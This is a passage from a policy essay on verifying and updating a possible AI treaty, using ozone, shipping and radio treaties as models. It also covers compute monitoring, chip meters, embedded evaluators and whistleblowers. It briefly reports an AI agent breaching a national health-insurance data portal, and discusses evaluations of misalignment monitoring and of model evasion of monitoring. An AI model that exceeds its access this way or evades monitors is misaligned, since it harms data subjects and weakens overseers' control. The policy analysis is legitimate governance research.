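The industry is divided on whether a common rule would benefit it. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a 2026 letter in which AI workers asked the US government to help pace development. Days earlier, Nvidia and Microsoft had led an open letter defending open-source AI. OpenAI signed that letter after a short delay, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia gains from both open and closed models because it sells chips to companies that run open ones and to companies that build closed ones.

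Maxwell and Briscoe think environmentalists should look for divisions like this and ally with the companies that would gain from regulation. Supporters of an AI treaty could do the same, but they would have to check which companies the details of a rule favoured. A limit on perplexity, for example, would favour companies that were better at reinforcement learning, much as lenient rules on HCFCs favoured DuPont over ICI.

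## Whether evasion by companies can be detected

A company that publicly supports a common rule can still gain by secretly breaking it. The Montreal Protocol relies on annual reports from governments, which in turn rely on what their companies tell them. In 2018 scientists found evidence that someone was making large amounts of CFC-11, which the treaty had banned worldwide since 2010. No government had reported this production. CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls it the first known substantive violation of the Protocol.

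### How scientists found unreported CFC-11

NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, measures CFC-11 at sites far from any factory. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, so the fall should have been speeding up as old insulating foam lost its remaining gas.

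The team used a simple model of the atmosphere to convert these rates into emissions. CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years on average before sunlight in the stratosphere destroys it, so roughly 1/57.5 of the total disappears each year. If the total falls by less than that, new emissions must have made up the difference. The table shows a rough version of the calculation, taking one part per trillion of CFC-11 in the atmosphere to weigh about 23,000 tonnes.

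| | 2002–2012 | After 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration, parts per trillion | about 246 | about 231 |
| CFC-11 in the air, tonnes | 5,660,000 | 5,310,000 |
| Destroyed each year | 98,000 | 92,000 |
| Yearly fall in the total | 48,000 | 23,000 |
| Emissions needed to explain the difference | 50,000 | 69,000 |
| Published estimate | 54,000 ± 3,000 | 67,000 ± 3,000 |

The published estimates put the rise at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

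Unusual winds could also have slowed the fall in CFC-11 concentration without any new emissions, by carrying less of the gas to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it. More detailed models suggested that such changes could account for as much as half of the estimated rise in emissions. But they could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, which pointed to new emissions in the north. Old foam was also an unlikely source, because its leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years.

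Air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii gave the first clue to where the CFC-11 was coming from. Autumn winds carry pollution there from Asia, and every autumn since 2009 the levels of two industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together. After 2012, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with them.

In 2019 Matt Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China. They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where stations are close enough to record a spike when the wind blows from Chinese industrial areas. They then used weather models to work out where the air in each spike had been and which pattern of emissions best fitted all the measurements. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (± 3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This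 was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest, because too little air from other regions reaches those two stations. The researchers also could not tell which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had already asked companies about their use of CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reports evidence from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that they used the chemical to make insulating foam. Their executives described this as common practice, and laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated. Companies willing to discuss the subject may not be typical, but EIA calculated that use on the scale they described could explain most of the emissions.

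### China's response and the fall in emissions

The Chinese government confirmed part of this. EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* reports that officials checked 19 foam companies. They found no CFCs at 12, found CFC-11 at one and were still investigating six. They also discovered two illegal producers. The trade publication Cooling Post reports that the authorities seized 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 from illegal plants in Liaoning and Henan, and found the chemical in materials from 10 of the 1,172 companies they investigated.

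But a centre under China's environment ministry insisted that significant use was "impossible", according to *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The article also reported that the authorities had seized 84 tonnes of CFC-11 in 14 cases from 2010 to mid-2018. That is about 1 percent of the extra CFC-11 that Rigby and colleagues estimated eastern China was emitting each year. Either inspectors had missed nearly all of the illegal production or the atmospheric estimate was badly wrong.

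Later measurements suggest that the inspectors had missed large-scale production. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that global emissions fell by 18,000 (±6,000) tonnes in one year and were down to about 52,000 tonnes by 2019, close to their level before the rise. Measurements from the Korean and Japanese stations put eastern China's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 (±3,000) less than in 2014–2017. A drop that large is hard to explain unless large-scale production had stopped. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 percent of the global fall, so emissions probably fell elsewhere too.

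Publicity and Chinese enforcement probably explain much of the fall, but perhaps not all of it. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, fell one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did. Some producers may therefore have cut back before scientists published anything.

The discovery also came late. Emissions started rising in 2013, but the first paper didn't appear until May 2018. By then much of the new CFC-11 was inside foam, which releases it over decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, and that it had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 in foam and equipment by 2020. Scientists could show that somebody was breaking the rules, and roughly where. They could not identify the producers, and could give only a wide range for how much had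 been made.

### Smuggling, feedstock and HFC-23

By 31 October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had reported their data for 2024, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). However, these data omit illegal production, because illegal factories do not report their output to their governments.

In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought CFC-12 into the United States because many cars there still had air conditioners that needed it, and factories in Russia and developing countries were still making it. Smuggling also avoided an American excise tax that by 1995 added about $160 to the price of a 30-pound cylinder. Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because importers did not need an allowance for recycled ones. A customs laboratory could identify CFC-12 but could not easily tell whether it was new. Other smugglers avoided the tax by declaring that a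 shipment was only passing through the United States on its way to Latin America. Estimates at the time put the illegal trade into the country at up to 10,000 tonnes a year. The licences that the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on in 1997 help to detect smuggling because officials can compare the exporting country's records with the importing country's.

The exemption for substances used as feedstock leaves another gap. It is based on the assumption that chemical plants use up nearly all of the feedstock, but the Protocol's technical panel has found that more escapes than it had thought. In November 2025 some governments proposed asking for more information on a voluntary basis, including about halon-1301, which manufacturers use to make the insecticide fipronil. Other governments objected to the extra work and questioned whether feedstock was the cause of the higher emissions, and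 the parties postponed the decision.

They did adopt a decision on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Factories can capture and destroy it, but doing so costs money. Atmospheric measurements imply that yearly emissions are 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than reports and industry estimates account for. The Kigali Amendment counts a tonne of HFC-23 as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the gap is equivalent to 142 to 197 million tonnes a year. The lower figure is close to the annual greenhouse gas emissions of the Netherlands.

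The measurements are good enough to suggest where to look, and one delegation wanted the Protocol's experts to examine the discrepancy that began in eastern China around 2015. Others objected to singling out a region, and the final text mentions none. It asks for another update on the global gap and invites governments to supply more data.

Much of the world has no monitoring stations close enough to trace emissions to a region. The parties are considering ten locations for new ones and set aside $100,000 for preparatory work in 2026. They will assess sites only if the countries concerned volunteer to take part, so a government that does not want its factories' emissions measured can decline. The parties also postponed a discussion of licensing and illegal trade, which a working group took up in July 2026 along with monitoring, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17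 July 2026* (2026).

### What happens to a country whose companies break the rules

The Protocol's non-compliance procedure, adopted in 1992, applies to governments, not companies. A government can report itself or another party, and the secretariat can also raise a problem. An Implementation Committee of ten parties asks the government to explain and usually works out a plan with it. The full meeting of the parties can then offer help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in the chemicals. The government has to deal with the offending companies under its own law.

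The first major case was Russia, which told the other parties in 1995 that it could not end CFC production by January 1996, as the treaty required of industrialised countries. Its economy had shrunk drastically since the collapse of the Soviet Union, and it did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund. The parties supported international aid for Russia on the condition that it report regularly, and allowed it to export the chemicals only to a few neighbouring countries. Russia objected to the restrictions. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, paid for Russian companies to switch to substitutes, and in 1998 ten governments pledged about $19 million to close the production plants. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, five years late.

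The parties have very rarely gone further. In November 2025 they suspended a country's trading rights for the first time, barring trade in HCFCs between North Korea and all other parties. They never formally declared China in breach over CFC-11. In 2018 they told the secretariat to work out possible responses to illegal production and to consult the Multilateral Fund about them. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* points out that this could have led to financial penalties or more help.

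Offering help first made sense for Russia, which admitted the problem and lacked the money to solve it. It would do little about a government hiding an AI project. It is also slow, whereas a developer can train a frontier model in a few months, and closing the data centre afterwards does not undo the training.

### Electricity and buildings

Scientists could detect CFC-11 from another country because it leaked into the shared atmosphere. Training an AI model leaves no chemical trace like this, but it uses a lot of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rates power monitoring as usable now for rough detection. Infrared images could also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat.

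How much this would reveal depends on the size of the training run. The table assumes 100 days of training on Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and needing 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Training run, operations | Chips | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (ceiling in the two draft treaties) | about 290 | 0.4 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | about 2,900 | 4 |
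| 10^26 (California and New York threshold) | about 29,000 | 40 |

A company would find it hard to hide a new 40-megawatt load from its electricity supplier, or the building and substation from a satellite. Construction also takes long enough to give other governments some warning. But a run just above the limit in the draft treaties could use only 0.4 megawatts, about as much as 330 American homes, and thousands of ordinary businesses use that much. Power monitoring could therefore help enforce a treaty with a high threshold, but would be nearly useless for finding a run that small.

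High power use does not show what a data centre's chips are doing. Data centres that serve chatbot users or simulate the climate also draw a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training. A company could also run an illegal training job inside a declared data centre, where high power use is expected.

Cloud companies know more, because they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if training runs were rare. If 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs were training runs, and the software was wrong about 5 percent of jobs of either kind, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would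 be false. Inspectors could check 590 jobs, but they might still miss a developer that disguised its work, split it among several cloud companies or used its own data centre. The tests involved customers who were not trying to hide anything.

### Counting chips

An inventory would compare the chips that manufacturers have shipped with those that data centres have declared. This is promising because few companies make advanced chips, but small errors would matter. If a country had received a million H100s and its data centres declared 970,000, the missing 3 percent would be enough for the 10^26 run in the table. Some of the missing chips would be broken, in transit or in warehouses, so inspectors would need serial numbers and visits to rule out a secret data centre. An inventory would also not show what the declared chips were computing.

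Meters on the chips could fill that gap by counting operations. H100s already have counters that do this, but they were designed for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's basic software. Ansari describes sturdier designs, including one that would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 400 million to the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5 percent. But Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If work began now, inspectors could start relying on them sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

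Ansari argues that a meter should show when someone has tampered with it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment. The meter would then not have to be impossible to break, but inspectors would still have to visit the chips to check for tampering.

Existing rules use none of these checks. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to verify them.

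### Evaluators inside the company

People who work inside a company can learn things that no meter would record, such as what a model is for and whether staff ignored a warning. In autumn 2026 two leading developers agreed to give outside evaluators some inside access. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

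METR had already shown why access to unpublished information matters. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A government with only the published report would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring.

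An evaluator with this access could probably notice a large undeclared training run, because it would take up chips that other teams wanted. But six people cannot follow everything in a large company, and they may not hear about a project that managers keep to a small group. The arrangements are also voluntary, unlike a bank examiner's access, so a company planning to break a treaty could end the agreement or never sign one. A treaty could require developers to admit evaluators and could protect the evaluators' right to report to a regulator. These rules would also need to apply in China, where the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI give other governments no access.

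### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from its evaluators. In shipping, they have an unusually strong financial incentive to do so. The American statute that implements MARPOL lets a court pay up to half of a fine to people whose information led to the conviction. If a court fines a shipowner $2 million, an engineer who photographed an illegal pipe for dumping oily water could receive $1 million. American prosecutors have relied on whistleblowers in many of their ship pollution cases, including some about discharges far out at sea.

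California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks and report a catastrophic danger, but it offers no reward. A reward might need to be very large, because AI researchers often own shares in their company. Someone with $5 million in shares could lose more by exposing a violation than they would receive from a percentage of California's maximum fine, which is $1 million. Whistleblowers are also least likely to come forward in a secret government project, where staff could go to prison for talking and where they would be most important to enforcing a treaty. As AI systems do more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a training run.

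Incident reports might reveal an undeclared model if it escaped or caused damage, but they would miss a run that went smoothly. They also depend on the company to notice the incident, recognise that it matters and tell the right government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

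A breach like this one might not count as a critical safety incident under California's or New York's law, and neither law requires a developer to tell a foreign government. A treaty could require the developer to notify its own regulator, and the regulator to notify the country affected. It could also let both governments check what happened. Australia's portal and OpenAI's systems would each normally log the agent's activity, so investigators could compare the two logs, much as customs officers compare import and export licences. This would work only if the victim noticed the breach or the developer reported it.

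## Whether treaty rules can change as fast as the technology

If an AI treaty's rules no longer covered the most dangerous models, inspectors could catch every violation and still miss those models. Governments could rarely negotiate and ratify a new treaty in time to fix this. The ozone, shipping and radio treaties all have quicker procedures for changing their rules, though some of these procedures can bind a government to a change it never approved.

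### Adjustments and amendments to the ozone treaty

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty through a decision called an adjustment. Article 2 requires the secretariat to circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, even those that voted against it, and takes effect six months after governments receive formal notice, unless the decision sets another date. An adjustment therefore normally takes at least about 12 months from proposal to effect.

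An adjustment cannot add a chemical to the treaty. That takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The parties used both procedures in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustments, which sped up the cuts in CFCs and halons, took effect on 7 March 1991, about eight months later. The amendment added chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride and created the Multilateral Fund. It needed only 20 ratifications but did not take effect until 10 August 1992, more than 25 months after the meeting.

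After a treaty changes, governments have to change their own rules for companies. In November 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production earlier, by 1996, but the EPA did not issue its final rule on the new deadline until December 1993.

### Silence as consent in the shipping treaties

Early shipping treaties usually required two-thirds of member states to accept a change before it took effect, so failing to reply had the same effect as opposing the change. IMO's *Conventions* reports that governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances. In 1974 governments put the stalled amendments into a new convention, the version of SOLAS that applies today.

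The new convention treats silence as consent, a method called tacit acceptance. IMO's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life* (2004) sets out the steps for most technical rules:

1. The IMO circulates the proposal at least six months before its safety committee considers it.
2. Two-thirds of the SOLAS governments present and voting in the committee adopt it.
3. Governments have two years to object, which the committee can shorten to one. The change fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
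4. If it survives, the change takes effect six months later.

The shortest lawful time is 6 + 12 + 6 = 24 months. The 2004 amendments took slightly longer, even without counting the first step. Governments adopted them on 20 May 2004, and they took effect on 1 July 2006.

MARPOL, the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), can be two months faster because it allows an objection period as short as ten months. The IMO came close to this minimum with a rule requiring large ships to report their fuel consumption. Governments adopted it on 28 October 2016. Under the IMO resolution, they had until 1 September 2017 to object, and the rule would take effect on 1 March 2018.

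These minimums leave out the time governments need to agree on a proposal. After the tanker *Erika* broke up in December 1999, governments adopted a faster phase-out of single-hulled tankers in April 2001. It took effect in September 2002, almost 33 months after the spill. Governments have also deliberately slowed some changes. SOLAS amendments now normally take effect only once every four years, because shipowners and regulators wanted fewer changes to keep up with.

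### Waiting for the next radio conference

The ITU's members revise the Radio Regulations at world radiocommunication conferences, normally held three to four years apart. Each conference proposes most of the next one's agenda so that engineers can study the options in between. This means a long wait before the vote, but the treaty sets no minimum delay after it, because a conference can choose when its decisions take effect.

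In November 2015, for example, a conference put high-frequency bands for 5G mobile networks on the agenda for the next conference, which agreed on the bands in November 2019. The changes took effect on 1 January 2021, more than five years after the subject reached the agenda. A government that signs the revised rules applies them provisionally. If it says nothing for three years after they take effect, it counts as having consented.

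| Procedure | Shortest lawful time from proposal to effect | Example | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | About 12 months, unless the parties set an earlier date | London, 1990 | 8 months |
| Montreal Protocol amendment | 6 months' notice plus ratification | London, 1990 | 25 months |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | 24 months | 2004 amendments | 25 months |
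| MARPOL tacit acceptance | 22 months | Fuel reporting, 2016 | 16 months |
| Radio Regulations | No fixed minimum, but conferences are 3–4 years apart | 5G bands, 2019 | 13 months |

These delays matter less for ships and chemicals than they would for AI. A ship may stay in service for 25 years, and a kilogram of CFC-11 damages the ozone layer as much now as it did in 1987.

### How far AI could advance in the meantime

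METR measures AI progress by "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this as how long people with relevant expertise typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

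If that trend held, the growth factor over any delay would be 2 raised to the number of doublings. The last column of the table assumes a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.33 | 2^3.33 ≈ 10-fold | about 270 hours, or seven weeks' work |
| 24 months | 24 ÷ 3.6 = 6.67 | 2^6.67 ≈ 100-fold | about 2,700 hours, or 16 months' work |
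| 48 months | 48 ÷ 3.6 = 13.33 | 2^13.33 ≈ 10,000-fold | about 280,000 hours, or 140 years' work |

The last row extrapolates far beyond anything METR could test, since nobody can time a person on a task that takes 140 years. But the doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

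A time horizon does not measure how long a model runs, how reliable it is beyond the 50 percent mark, or how dangerous it is. It is also of little use for judging how well models do work whose quality is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models are still improving at this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above" it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

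*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with data from inside AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read the table as a forecast of what AI will do in an ordinary office. But a slow treaty could still fall behind, because even if horizons doubled only every 10.8 months, a third as fast, they would grow almost fivefold during the 24 months that SOLAS requires.

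### Why a compute threshold ages

A treaty could count the operations used to train a model, as the compute-cap treaties would, and so avoid having to measure the model's ability. But better algorithms let developers train more able models with the same number of operations. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's law, which defines a frontier model by that number, had taken effect only in January of that year.

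Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could by itself miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

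Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. Governments using the SOLAS procedure would need at least two years to lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. By then, the new threshold would barely cover a model as capable as the ones that had prompted the change.

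backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models probably did use more than 10^26, and that the danger depends on how much compute the most harmful abilities require. If Nesov is right, the threshold still catches the leading models, but better algorithms will keep reducing what it covers.

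Governments cannot keep lowering the threshold forever either. At the same threefold rate, it would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over four years, and a training run of that size can use so little electricity that its consumption looks like that of an ordinary business.

Other single measures have similar problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it evades monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems. The combination would be harder to game than one number, but tests also become outdated. METR had to add longer and more open-ended tasks to keep up with recent models.

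### Keeping the rules current

One remedy is to put goals in the treaty and technical details in annexes that are easier to change, as SOLAS does. Most of its technical rules change by tacit acceptance, while changes to its main articles and the chapter on surveys and certificates need express acceptance by two-thirds of governments. An AI treaty could require governments to keep dangerous models secure, with the thresholds and tests set in an annex.

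This works best for details that few governments care about. An AI threshold decides which companies the treaty covers, so governments would argue over the annex almost as hard as over the treaty. The Net-Zero Framework was also formally a change to an annex. Negotiators would also have to define the subject broadly from the start. If a cap covered only pretraining, lowering it would be like an ozone adjustment, but extending it to reinforcement learning would be like adding a chemical and could take years to ratify.

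Expert panels can settle some of the facts before governments meet. Under Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, the parties review its controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. They must base any adjustments on these reviews. The technology panel also reports every year on which substitutes work. Many of its members come from industry, which gives it practical knowledge but also conflicts of interest.

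An AI panel would have to report every few months and would need data that companies keep secret. Finke considers letting an expert council decide when to relax a compute cap, but points out that governments might weigh the risks differently. One might worry most about unemployment and another about AI escaping human control, and either could see the council's decision as a limit on its sovereignty. Governments would object less if a panel only estimated, each quarter, how much compute it took to match last year's best model. They would then know how far their compute threshold had fallen behind advances in efficiency.

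National regulators can move faster than any of these bodies. The US government suspended two Anthropic models three days after their launch. In the EU, the European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold by a decision that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, usually within three months. It can also apply the same duties to an equally capable model below the threshold. A treaty could require every government to give its regulator powers like these. But a government that wanted to protect its developers could update its rules slowly, so the treaty would still need a common minimum, which regulators could exceed, as the Montreal Protocol lets its parties do.

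Automatic review dates at least make governments look at old rules. From 2027, a California agency must recommend changes each year to the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can adopt them. Finke considers a fixed end date simple and easy to verify, but warns that developers could use the final months to prepare for a burst of training, and that interested groups would know when to lobby.

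A stronger version would tighten the rule by default, for example by cutting the treaty's compute threshold by two-thirds every year unless the parties voted to stop. If governments could not agree, they would be left with a stricter rule instead of an outdated one. The Montreal Protocol's first schedule was a little like this, because it set the dates of later cuts in advance. However, if algorithms improved more slowly than the formula assumed, the treaty would start to restrict universities and small companies whose models were harmless.

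### Rules that states did not choose

Faster procedures give each government less control over its own obligations. A party that loses a vote on an ozone adjustment must obey it or leave the treaty. In practice, the parties have agreed on every adjustment by consensus, which has made this rule easier to accept. Consensus might be harder to reach under an AI treaty, since one vote could cost a country's leading company billions of dollars.

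The shipping treaties let governments opt out of changes. A government that objects to a SOLAS change in time does not have to apply it, and others can exempt themselves for up to a year. Under MARPOL, a party can declare that a change to an annex will not bind it without its express approval. However, once a SOLAS change is in force, other countries need not accept the objector's certificates on that subject, so its shipowners may have to follow the rule anyway to use those countries' ports.

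Tacit acceptance also moves decisions from legislatures to officials. The *US Code* (2018) lets the Secretary of State respond to most changes to MARPOL's annexes after consulting the responsible agencies, without a new Senate vote. Smaller governments may not have enough experts to study a proposal before the deadline to object, so their silence is weak evidence that they agree.

American courts have resisted giving international bodies this kind of power. In 2006 a federal appeals court considered whether the EPA had granted larger exemptions for methyl bromide than the parties to the Montreal Protocol had approved. It held that American courts could not enforce the parties' decisions on those exemptions as law, partly because doing so would raise constitutional doubts about letting an international body legislate for the United States. A company might use the same argument against an AI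 threshold that a treaty body had changed after ratification.

Congress had already avoided this difficulty for the ozone limits in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which require the EPA to speed up its phase-out if the parties adopt a faster schedule. A statute implementing an AI treaty could likewise require an American regulator to adopt each new threshold, perhaps after giving Congress a few weeks to object.
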